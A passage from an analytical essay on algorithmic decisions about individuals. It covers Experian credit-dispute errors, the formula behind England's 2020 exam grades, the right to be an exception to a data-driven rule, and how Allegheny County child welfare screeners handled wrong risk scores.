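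In the Experian case, the judge dismissed some claims as too late but let the CFPB amend them, and in October 2025 she refused to dismiss the revised complaint. The two sides were still gathering evidence in January 2026, according to the CFPB's page on the lawsuit, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025). The revised complaint covers deleted debts that reappear in credit files. Experian blocks a lender from reporting a deleted account again, but if the lender sells the debt, the buyer can report it under a new name. The CFPB says Experian could catch many of these debts by comparing the original lender's name, the balance and the date of the first missed payment.

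### Mass-produced disputes and false corrections

Credit bureaus have a problem with disputes that are not genuine. *Credit repair* firms charge people to challenge bad entries on their reports, and some challenge accurate ones. The Act requires a bureau to delete an entry it cannot verify in time, so a firm that disputes every debt on a client's file may get an accurate one removed because a lender is slow to answer. The next lender then cannot see that the client defaulted, and may offer a loan that the client cannot repay.

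Deleting a disputed entry doesn't prove that it was wrong. According to the CFPB, Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries between February 2019 and February 2020 instead of investigating them within 30 days. It later processed the disputes and restored some of the entries.

The CFPB now largely shares the industry's view of complaints. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) quotes the CFPB telling Congress that "credit repair scammers" submit large numbers of duplicate complaints, many of them fraudulent. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) adds that large language models and AI agents are increasing the burden. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud. One credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90 per cent of them. Either fraudsters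 targeted that bureau far more than the other two, which hold much the same data, or it labelled complaints as fraud far more readily.

In 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint website to deter abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). People must now verify an email address and a phone number, and dispute an entry with the credit bureaus before they complain about it (Kiplinger, *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*). The second requirement is reasonable in principle, since the bureau should have a chance to fix the error first, but it is harder to apply fairly. About 90 per cent of consumers in the CFPB's data said they had already disputed the problem, but Equifax confirmed a prior dispute in only about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent. Experian confirmed one at least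 as often as consumers claimed it. These differences probably reflect the companies' record-keeping more than consumers' behaviour.

In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing consumers' own descriptions of their complaints. The National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) reports the agency's argument that these were unverified and one-sided and could unfairly damage companies. Although this is true of any single complaint, the descriptions together let outsiders see whether a company kept rejecting the same kind of evidence.

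Filtering disputes by who appears to have written them is a poor way to protect accurate data. An honest person may copy a template or pay for help, and Sheppard's certified letter evidently looked suspicious to TransUnion. The CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods of detecting third parties were too broad and had led them to dismiss legitimate concerns. The Act already lets a bureau reject a frivolous dispute, including one that gives too little information to investigate. A bureau can use that power to reject identical letters that include no evidence and still read a letter that encloses a settlement agreement.

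Disputes correct many errors. In the FTC's study, about four in five of the people who found a potential error had their file changed. Disputing probably works best when the lender's own record is right and the credit bureau's copy is out of date or garbled, because even a quick look will show the lender the difference. It works much less well when the lender's record is itself wrong, as with the settled credit card. The credit bureau has the man's letter but cannot see the card company's correspondence, and the card company's employee may have only a code.

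Some of these disputes would take little work to resolve. Bankruptcy court records can show whether a court has discharged a debt, and the CFPB complains that Experian does not consult them. For a settlement, Experian could send the card company the settlement letter and ask whether it agreed to accept $3,000. An employee would then have to look for the agreement. If Experian asks only whether the account's status is correct, the employee can answer from the same balance that the man is disputing.

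## England's 2020 exam grades and pupils unlike those before them

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Pupils still needed grades, most urgently the 18-year-olds taking A levels, which universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exam regulator, devised a formula to calculate the grades. It assumed that a school's 2020 class would do about as well as its recent ones, after allowing for differences in the pupils' earlier exam results, much as Robodebt's rule had assumed that people earn the same amount all year. Ofqual's assumption was fair for most classes, but a pupil unlike her predecessors could get the wrong grade even when every figure in the calculation was correct.

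### How Ofqual calculated a grade

For each pupil, schools sent the exam boards the grade that teachers thought the pupil would have achieved and the pupil's position in a rank order of everyone taking the subject at that school. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains why the regulator relied mainly on the rank order. In earlier research, teachers had put pupils in roughly the right order, but about a third of their predicted grades were too high and a sixth too low. Using the teachers' grades unchanged in 2020 would have raised the share of A-stars, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent to 13.9 per cent in one year. It would also have been unfair to pupils at stricter schools, because some schools had graded more generously than others.

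So the formula kept the teachers' order and worked out for itself how many of each grade a class should get. For a given school, subject and grade, it was:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the share of the 2020 class predicted to reach that grade or better.
- *c* is the share of the school's past pupils in the subject who reached it, over three years for A levels.
- *p* is the share of those past pupils who would have reached it if they had done as well as pupils across the country with similar results at 16, in exams called GCSEs.
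- *q* is the same prediction for the 2020 class.
- *r* is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, among the past pupils or the 2020 class, whichever is lower.

The difference between *q* and *p* measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 class was than earlier ones. When the boards could find GCSE results for only some pupils, *r* reduced the adjustment. In Ofqual's example, they matched 31 of 35 pupils, so *r* was 0.89 and the formula applied 89 per cent of the difference.

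To calculate *p* and *q*, the boards sorted pupils nationally into ten groups by their average GCSE result and looked up how each group had done in the subject. In the report's example table, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top group got an A-star and 78.6 per cent got at least an A. In the fourth group, the figures were 1.1 and 12.3 per cent.

### A class of ten

Suppose a school has entered 30 pupils for a subject over three years, all from the fourth group. None got an A-star, three got an A, nine a B, nine a C and nine something lower. In 2020 it has ten pupils, nine from the fourth group and one girl from the top group. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A-star. The boards have everyone's GCSE results, so *r* is 1.

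For A-stars, *q* is the average of one pupil at 36.1 per cent and nine at 1.1 per cent, which is 4.6 per cent. The other rows work the same way.

| Grade or better | *c* | *p* | *q* | *P* | Pupils out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-star | 0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 12.3% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 2 |
| B | 40% | 40.3% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 5 |
| C | 70% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 7 |

The boards then went down the rank order. The first two pupils get an A, the next three a B and the next two a C. The girl gets an A rather than an A* because 3.5 per cent of ten pupils is about a third of a pupil, which rounds to none.

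An A could have been her true grade, since most pupils with her GCSE results did not get an A-star. But if 100 schools each had a girl like her in a class like hers, about 36 of those girls would have earned an A-star, going by the national figures, and this step would not give an A-star to any of them.

A last step could still change her grade. The boards gave every pupil a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the national grade boundaries until the results matched a national prediction for the subject. Her mark would be about 589, and the A-star boundary started at 600. She would get an A-star if that boundary fell by 12 marks, which would depend on results across the country.

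Checking her data would have little effect on her own result. Suppose the boards had failed to find her GCSE results because she took them under a different surname. The other nine pupils look like their predecessors, so *q* equals *p* and the class gets the school's past results, with one A, three Bs and three Cs. Finding her record restores the figures in the table, which raises the second pupil from a B to an A and the fifth from a C to a B. Her notional mark rises from 550 to 589, but she gets an A either way.

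### Why a smaller class would have helped her

Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups, and gave the teachers' grades more weight there. It measured size by the *harmonic mean* of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

*H* = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ pupils in 2020 + 0.5 ÷ past pupils)

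If *H* was below 5, or the school had no past results in the subject, pupils got the grades their teachers had predicted. If *H* was 15 or more, the teachers' grades had no weight. Between the two, their weight was (15 − *H*) ÷ 10. The class of ten, with 30 past pupils, has an *H* of exactly 15, the lowest value at which the formula completely replaced the teachers' grades.

If the school had entered half as many pupils each year, the girl would have had four classmates and 15 predecessors, and *H* would be 7.5. The teachers' grades would then count for 75 per cent. The teachers predicted an A-star for 20 per cent of pupils, and the formula alone gives 7 per cent, so the weighted average is about 17 per cent. In a class of five, that is 0.84 of a pupil, which rounds up to one, so the girl would get her A-star with the same GCSE results and the same teachers.

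Ofqual knew that this rule would favour small classes. It decided against offsetting the effect by lowering other pupils' grades, because it judged that pupils in large classes would then get lower grades than the evidence supported. The share of A-level entries graded A or A-star rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German, where classes are often small, but by 0.8 in maths. It rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that changes also differ between types of school in a normal year, but class size probably explains part of the gap.

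Across all A levels, the process lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000 of 718,276, and raised only 2.2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of all entries fell by two or more.

### What an appeal could put right

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. According to FE Week's *Exams 2020* (2020), they could not appeal themselves, but their school or college could appeal for them if it had made an error in its submission or if the exam board had made a mistake in calculating or communicating a grade.

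A school could also argue that its past pupils were not representative of the current ones. The examples in Ofqual's *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs* (2020) include a single-sex school that had begun to admit both sexes, a fire or flood that had affected an earlier year's results, and pupils of unusually high or low ability whose grades fell outside the school's recent pattern. The exam board Pearson described this ground as using "the wrong data", which is sensible because even accurate results for one group of pupils can be the wrong data for predicting another group's grades.

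The evidence rules made this ground hard to use for a single pupil. Pearson's *Making an appeal because of an 'Exceptional Factor'* (2020) asked for objective information about what had happened at the school, or statistics comparing the 2020 pupils with earlier ones. It excluded inspection reports, information about staff changes, and mock exam results for 2020 alone, although a separate route for appeals based on mock grades was due to follow. One possible argument was that the teachers' grades for 2020 were distributed very differently from the school's past results. But one A-star in a class of ten barely changes a distribution, so the girl in the example would have had a weak case.

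The table compares her with three other pupils. The first two are invented. The third is from Ofqual's worked example, in which the formula gives a U (ungraded) to the lowest-ranked pupil in a class of 35.

| Pupil | Problem with the data | Whether checking it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 12th because of a typing error, but should be 2nd | Wrong value | Yes, the school can correct the rank |
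| One of the first girls at a former boys' school | Past results describe different pupils | Yes, if the board uses other results for comparison |
| The strongest pupil at an unchanged school | None | Hardly, because her teachers' opinion has no weight in the formula |
| Ranked last of 35, but expected to pass | None | No, because the predicted results include one U |

For the last two pupils, someone would have to review evidence of their own work, such as essays or coursework marks, and count it towards the grade. The formula used their GCSE results only to describe the class as a whole, so even a flawless GCSE record could not directly raise a pupil's own grade.

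### The reversal

On 17 August, four days after the A-level results, Ofqual abandoned the formula's reductions (Ofqual, *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification*, 2020). Every pupil received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. In effect, Ofqual overrode the grades the formula had lowered across the whole country, without changing the formula or the past results it used.

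The girl in the example now gets her A-star, and so does every other pupil whose teachers predicted one, whether or not they would have earned it in an exam. Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020) acknowledges that pupils received higher grades, on average, than exams would probably have given them. The reversal did not help a talented pupil at a school with poor past results if her teachers had underestimated her, because the calculated grade and the teachers' grade were both too low.

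The data still needed checking. Schools and colleges challenged 31,435 GCSE, AS and A-level grades that year, about 0.5 per cent of the total, and the boards changed 4,650 of them, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). The most common reason for an appeal was an error by the school or college.

### Why rules fail on rare cases

Ofqual's rule was simple, but machine-learning models can fail for similar reasons. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) describe four ways a person can become an exception.

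A model may misjudge unusual people because the past data contains too few people like them. Training usually aims to reduce a model's average error, which a handful of rare cases barely affects. The model may also be too simple, as when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Or circumstances may have changed since the data was collected, as they had at the boys' school. Lastly, the data may omit whatever distinguishes two kinds of people. Cen and Raghavan's example is a computer science department that selects graduate students only by their grades and undergraduate subject. It cannot tell apart two history graduates with the same marks, one of whom has spent five years writing software, so it treats both like the more common kind of history graduate.

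An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are exceptional and the model is wrong about 30 per cent of them, but about only 2 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is:

(0.01 × 30%) + (0.99 × 2%) = 0.30% + 1.98% = 2.28%

In 100,000 decisions, that is 300 errors among 1,000 exceptional people and 1,980 among the other 99,000. A buyer who reads that the model is 97.7 per cent accurate would have no reason to suspect that it is wrong about almost one in three of some group. The developer also has little incentive to check, because halving the error rate for exceptional cases, from 30 to 15 per cent, would reduce the overall error rate only from 2.28 to 2.13 per cent. Reducing the error rate for ordinary cases from 2 to 1.85 per cent would have about the same effect.

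Testing can miss the problem too. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about ten exceptional ones. If the model got three of those wrong, the true error rate for the group could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent. To measure it properly, the tester has to collect more exceptional cases on purpose, which requires knowing what makes them exceptional.

Ofqual tested its formula on 2019 results. Excluding classes of fewer than ten, the formula placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By that measure, giving an A to a pupil who earned an A-star counts as a success. Ofqual also checked for bias by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other characteristics, and found no evidence that the process had introduced any. These checks were worthwhile, but they could easily miss strong pupils at schools with weak past results, because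 those pupils are not a demographic group.

Even a comparison between groups can hide a difference if it averages across all grades. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments to teachers' grades were similar overall for pupils of higher and lower socioeconomic status. But the adjustments were larger for pupils of higher status at A and A-star, and smaller for them at lower grades.

### What more data and better models can fix

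More data helps when there are too few examples. If 1 per cent of people belong to an unusual group, a dataset of 10,000 people contains about 100 of them and one of a million about 10,000, which may be plenty to learn from. A more flexible model can also fit a curve that a simpler one would flatten.

Neither can supply a fact that nobody recorded. SAVE, the US citizenship check, could not have recognised a naturalised citizen from an outdated record, however many other voters' records it searched. Passport data helped in Texas because it added a new kind of record about each person.

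Taking more detail about each person into account also leaves less evidence of what happens to people like them. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical model that compares a patient with similar past patients. The more characteristics it uses, the fewer patients match on all of them. With 10,000 past patients and ten yes-or-no characteristics, each splitting the group in half, only about ten would match any one patient exactly. More sophisticated methods can also use partial matches, but only by assuming that the differences they ignore don't matter.

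Adding more old data can also make predictions more misleading. If a boys' school starts admitting girls, another ten years of boys' results would not show how the first girls will do, and might make predictions of the girls' grades look more certain than they are.

Most models can use only the inputs their designers chose. Newer models that accept ordinary text can also use a doctor's letter or an employer's explanation that fits no field on a form. That could help someone like the warehouse worker in the Dutch guidance, who was late because of a dental appointment, but only if somebody asks him why he was late and puts the answer in the file.

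### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl offered the best-known argument for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it has usually been right about him. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it contains no mistakes, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to take into account.

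The broken leg in Meehl's example is easy to verify, and its effect on the evening is hardly in doubt. Few of the facts that lead people to reject a formula are as strong, so the example is not a general case for human judgement. A caseworker who thinks a claimant "seems honest" has a much weaker reason to reject a fraud flag than one who has the claimant's payslip.

On average, people predict somewhat less accurately than formulas. Aegisdottir (2006) combined 67 studies from 56 years of research comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical predictions. In the most rigorous group of studies, the statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate, though the advantage varied with the kind of prediction and the information available. In an early study of prisoners up for parole, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple tally of 21 factors at predicting who would succeed, but much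 worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every case.

Such comparisons do not show what happens when people can see the formula's answer and choose when to depart from it. In 1989, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviewed the limited research on that question. Exceptions do exist, but the three concluded that clinicians identified too many and would have done better by always following the formula.

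The error rates in the earlier sum show why this is hard even for someone who can recognise every exceptional case. The model is wrong about 300 of the 1,000 exceptional people and right about the other 700. If each decision is a yes or no, an assessor who reverses all 1,000 will correct 300 errors and create 700 new ones. An assessor who knows only that a person is unusual should therefore look for more information about them rather than reverse the decision. The assessor needs a fact equivalent to the broken leg, such as the employer's dates of work in the Robodebt example.

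An assessor who sees exceptions where there are none will do more harm. Suppose she wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the 99,000 ordinary cases and reverses those decisions as well. She will have reversed 4,950 decisions, of which 4,851 were correct. If she instead asks for one more document in each of those cases, she will cause delay and some annoyance, but most of the decisions will stay correct.

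In 2020, teachers had seen the pupils' work, which the formula did not use, but they predicted A-stars for 13.9 per cent of entries. If the true share had stayed at the 2019 level of 7.7 per cent, at most 55 per cent of those predictions could have been right. The teachers' prediction of an A-star for the girl should therefore raise our estimate of her chances above the 36 per cent for pupils with her GCSE results, but it is far from proof. Before the reversal, the grading system did not use her teachers' prediction because her class had ten pupils. Afterwards, the prediction was accepted without any check. Neither approach included gathering better evidence about her.

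### A right to be an exception

Psychologists argued about whether it was fair to apply group statistics to individuals long before machine learning. In the 1940s, Gordon Allport objected that if 80 per cent of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He may differ from the others in ways that the statistic leaves out. Taken literally, the objection would rule out most medicine and all insurance, but it has more force when an organisation is about to harm someone because of the figure.

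Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right based on this concern. They argue that, even when a rule is accurate overall, an organisation should take enough care to exclude the possibility that a particular person is an exception before assuming that the rule suits them. How much care is enough should depend on how much harm the decision could do. If the potential harm is serious, the organisation should start by assuming that the person is an exception.

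They would judge this care by three things:

- *Individualization* is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account.
- *Uncertainty* is how much doubt remains. Some of it is *epistemic*, meaning that more information would reduce it, and some is *aleatoric*, meaning that nothing available at the time could.
- *Harm* is what the person stands to lose, which determines how much uncertainty is acceptable.

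Sometimes a harmful decision cannot be justified even with more information. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of a rule that would imprison a newborn for life if it predicted that the child would grow up to commit murder. Even if the rule used every fact available at birth, whether the child became a murderer would depend too much on what happened later. They find a legal precedent in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts had to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

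This is different from a right to have data corrected. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after using a secret risk-scoring formula. The court reasoned partly that Loomis could have denied or explained the information that went into his score. Cen and Raghavan object that this put too much of the burden on him, and that the formula's general accuracy did not show that it suited his case. Even if Loomis had confirmed every answer on his questionnaire, he could still have been an exception.

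By the same reasoning, a person can have a valid complaint even if the outcome is right. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but nobody would accept the method.

Cen and Raghavan say that the right would not entitle anybody to a different outcome, and that an organisation could respect it and still make mistakes. This is their answer to the concern that everyone with a bad result will claim to be an exception. They suggest a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination cases. The person would first have to show that the organisation had not properly considered harm, individualization or uncertainty. The organisation could reply that doing better would take too many resources or do disproportionate harm to others. The person could then win by proposing a workable alternative.

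Their answer leaves open the difficult question of how much care is enough. They offer no way to measure harm and refer to other legal frameworks for that. An agency handling millions of small payments could reasonably claim that a brief check is enough, and a family that depends on one of them could just as reasonably disagree.

The research on clinicians raises another objection. If people are bad at identifying exceptions, a duty to consider each person individually could lead to more errors, and confident or well-advised people might benefit most. I think this is a serious objection to giving assessors wide discretion, but a weaker one to requiring them to look for a specific, checkable fact before they do harm. In the UK's Child Benefit checks, consulting payroll records first was a form of individual consideration that required little intuition.

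There may also be no harmless option. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the course that does less harm, which works well when the choice is between stopping a payment and continuing it for another month. But grades are partly a competition, so if Ofqual gives the higher grade to every pupil whose grade is in doubt, it helps them at the expense of pupils from other years who compete with them for the same university places and jobs. Ofqual gave this as one of its reasons for adjusting the teachers' grades.

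Even so, the 2020 formula would have had difficulty meeting their standard in a class of ten or more. Its only measure of a pupil's own ability in the subject was their position in a rank order. A pupil who missed an A-star by 12 notional marks received the same A as one who missed it by 90, so neither the pupil nor a university could see how doubtful the grade was. The boards already had those marks and could have used them to identify the pupils closest to a boundary, then asked their schools for samples of work. They could not have done this for everyone, because they had hundreds of thousands of grades to settle by August.

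## How child welfare staff in Allegheny County handled wrong risk scores

Meehl and his colleagues concluded that people who can see a formula's answer depart from it too often, but this does not establish whether staff do so more often when the formula's input data is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave researchers a rare chance to find out. In 2016 and 2017, the software used wrong inputs to calculate some of the risk scores it showed to staff on the county's child welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones staff should have seen.

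The staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones, even though they did not see the inputs and apparently did not know about the fault.

### What the score measured

A teacher or relative who suspects neglect calls the hotline. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor decides. The county must investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but has discretion over most reports.

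Since August 2016, a machine-learning model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given staff a score from 1 to 20. It uses hundreds of items from county records about the people named in the report, including earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and mental health care. For each child, the original version predicted the chance of placement outside the home and the chance of another report. It put each prediction into one of 20 bands and showed staff only the highest band that any child reached on either prediction.

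If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. They did not need that approval to investigate a case with a low score.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

The software looked up the model's inputs in the county's databases as each report came in, and some lookups wrongly returned zero. For example, if a boy had three earlier neglect reports but the lookup returned zero, the model would treat him as never reported before, and the screener might see a score of 12 instead of the correct 19. A false zero is harder to notice than a blank because zero is a normal value.

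De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the county's records. Most of the scores staff had seen were right or nearly right. Some inputs differed for ordinary reasons, such as a change in who the alleged perpetrator was, but these changes probably affected the scores less.

The researchers compared decisions made from the tool's launch to December 2017 with decisions from January 2015 to July 2016. They left out reports that had no score, that the county had to investigate or that concerned a family already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports, which the county calls referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children.

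### How staff responded

Staff did use the tool. After its launch, the share of cases investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent among those that should have had the mandatory label. The share of all referrals investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county had capacity for only so many investigations.

The next table shows what staff did when the score or label was wrong.

| Referrals after the launch | Share investigated |
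|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | About 30% |

Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated those that should have scored higher about twice as often as the others, so they were not simply following the number. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

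The investigations suggest that staff had good reason for concern. After visiting the family, caseworkers opened a case and offered services in more than half of the investigations with an underestimated score of 11 to 15, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations in that range. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. However, they may have been reacting to the same family history as the screeners, and nobody knows what caseworkers would have found if they had visited the families who were not investigated.

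Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest score range, where staff were less likely to investigate overestimated cases than correctly scored ones. Even in that range, staff investigated 57 of every 100 families wrongly labelled as mandatory. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 could still need one, and the county investigated about 45 of every 100 referrals overall.

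Several things could explain the difference. A screener who finds three earlier reports in the boy's file has a concrete reason to reject a low score, but a nearly empty file gives her much weaker grounds for rejecting a high one. She may also worry more about missing a case of neglect than about sending someone on an unnecessary visit. She also needed approval to override the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland, who tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

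*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer version of the study, analysed 10,946 referrals from after the launch and 12,680 from before it. The analysis adjusted for the recalculated score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. It found a slight automation bias when the mandatory label was wrong. A missing label reduced the odds of an investigation by an estimated 20 per cent or so. A label shown in error roughly doubled the odds, but this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

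### Why access to the records helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could still consult both the call and the county's records. If the software missed earlier reports about the boy, the screener could find them in his file. Staff had also learned to make these decisions without a score, so they knew how to read the records themselves. The researchers could not test either explanation.

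For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Staff compared the score with what callers told them and asked why a family had so many reports. Separated parents who repeatedly reported each other could produce a high score even when the child was in no danger.

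Experience of screening without the tool may be less important. Only four of the nine screeners said they had done the job without it, four had not, and one was unsure. The group is too small to settle this, and at least five had been caseworkers, which could have taught them the same skills.

In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the data wrongly included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff chose to investigate.

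Access to the records would not have been enough in either case. Opening a file can show that a lookup failed, but not that the file itself has an error or gap. A supervisor who has too little information can send the report back and ask the screener to call the person who made the report.

Staff also need time to read the records they can access. Before the tool was introduced, the county required screeners to review the relevant records, but they could not do so efficiently. The county now makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. It says staff used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and reject a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The model assigned those risk levels, so the comparison favours the model, but a correct score could still alert a busy screener to a history she would otherwise miss.

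### Overrides that left the data wrong

When staff rejected a wrong score in 2016 or 2017, they left the input data unchanged, so the same failed lookup could produce another misleading score if someone reported the boy again. Overriding the score in the father's case also left him in the data.

The tool showed staff a score but none of the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen these inputs. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a file containing three would know something was wrong. But they also warn that staff might have trusted a summary of the inputs and stopped opening the files, making them more likely to miss children at risk. The study cannot show which would have happened.

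The county told staff little about the model because its designers and managers feared that staff would alter the data to get the score they wanted. Some staff experimented anyway by rerunning the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved, and colleagues guessed one another's scores as a game. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about wanting to remove items to see how the score changed.

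The county's concern was reasonable, because removing a father from the data is a correction if he is in jail but manipulation if he lives with the child. But a ban on changes would block both, and staff cannot report a wrong input if they don't know what the inputs are. Even a record of why staff overrode scores could have helped, because several notes reading "three earlier reports, score 12" would have pointed to the failed lookups.

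In other cases, the data is accurate but irrelevant, and overriding the score is the right response. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant to the family's present situation. GroupLens found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores.

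### What the study cannot establish

Fogliato and colleagues note that the errors depended partly on the characteristics of the case, so staff might have treated the affected families differently even if their scores had been right. For example, a false zero erases more information about a family with a long history, and that history is also a reason to investigate.

The results also don't prove that staff noticed anything wrong with a score. A screener who ignored the number and judged each case from the call and the file would produce much the same pattern, and there is some evidence that this happened. In the longer version, decisions became clearly more closely tied to the mandatory label after the launch, but not to the score as a whole, though a further check suggested that high scores had some influence. So some wrong scores may have done little harm because staff paid them little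 attention.

Even the recalculated score was only a prediction, so a decision that matched it could still be wrong. Testing these questions directly would mean giving staff false scores about real children, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call unethical.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments rely far too much on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight, including some about the Allegheny tool. Most of the research he reviewed found that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept poor recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more.

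Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green's other objection is political. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt, and managers and suppliers can blame the employee who approved the result if the algorithm goes wrong. Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned.

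Green acknowledges the Allegheny findings but contrasts them with other research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny study counts against any claim that people can never protect others from an algorithm's errors. But it conflicts with his argument less than it first appears to, because the staff had an easier task than the one he describes. A screener can see that a boy has three earlier reports by opening his file, even if she can't predict foster care better than the model. People who are poor at judging predictions may still be good at finding missing facts, if they have access to those facts and time to look.

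The study also partly supports Green's political objection. Staff limited the harm from the wrong scores, but their overrides did not fix the software. The county later cited the results as evidence that staff used the tool without relying on it too heavily. That is a fair reading of the 2016 and 2017 data, but it would be a poor reason to worry less about faulty inputs, especially since staff still investigated most of the families wrongly labelled as mandatory.

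Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that any planned human checks work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. The Allegheny study is close to the kind of evidence he wants, but it appeared more than three years after the tool went into use. Green also calls for research on whether requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides improves decisions. In Allegheny, that requirement may have stopped some careless rejections of high-risk cases, but it also made it harder for staff to override a high score they doubted.

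### Changes to the tool since the study

The county has changed the tool considerably since the fault. The second version, from December 2018, had a new algorithm, data sources and policies (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Later versions no longer predict whether someone will report the child again, because a high score on that measure could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

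As of the county's 2024 review, the software also preselected some decisions:

| Score | Children in the household | What staff see | Preselected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" instead of a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

Supervisors can change the preselected decision, and the county says they regularly do. But the low-risk default could make a fault like the one in 2016 more dangerous. In the original version, staff who saw a false 12 only had to reject a misleading number. Now, if the hypothetical boy is nine and has no younger siblings, a false 12 would also cause the tool to preselect the decision not to investigate. Staff handled this kind of error best in the original study, but those results may not apply to the newer design.

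Later evaluations have focused on the tool's overall effects. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a county-commissioned study by two Stanford researchers. They found that the county investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk children after introducing the tool, and that gaps between Black and white children narrowed. Fogliato and colleagues had found no effect on disparities in the first 17 months. The Stanford study covered a later version of the tool and overlapped with the pandemic, and the county had also changed other practices, so the tool may not have caused all of these changes. The evaluation did not measure whether staff could still catch wrong inputs.

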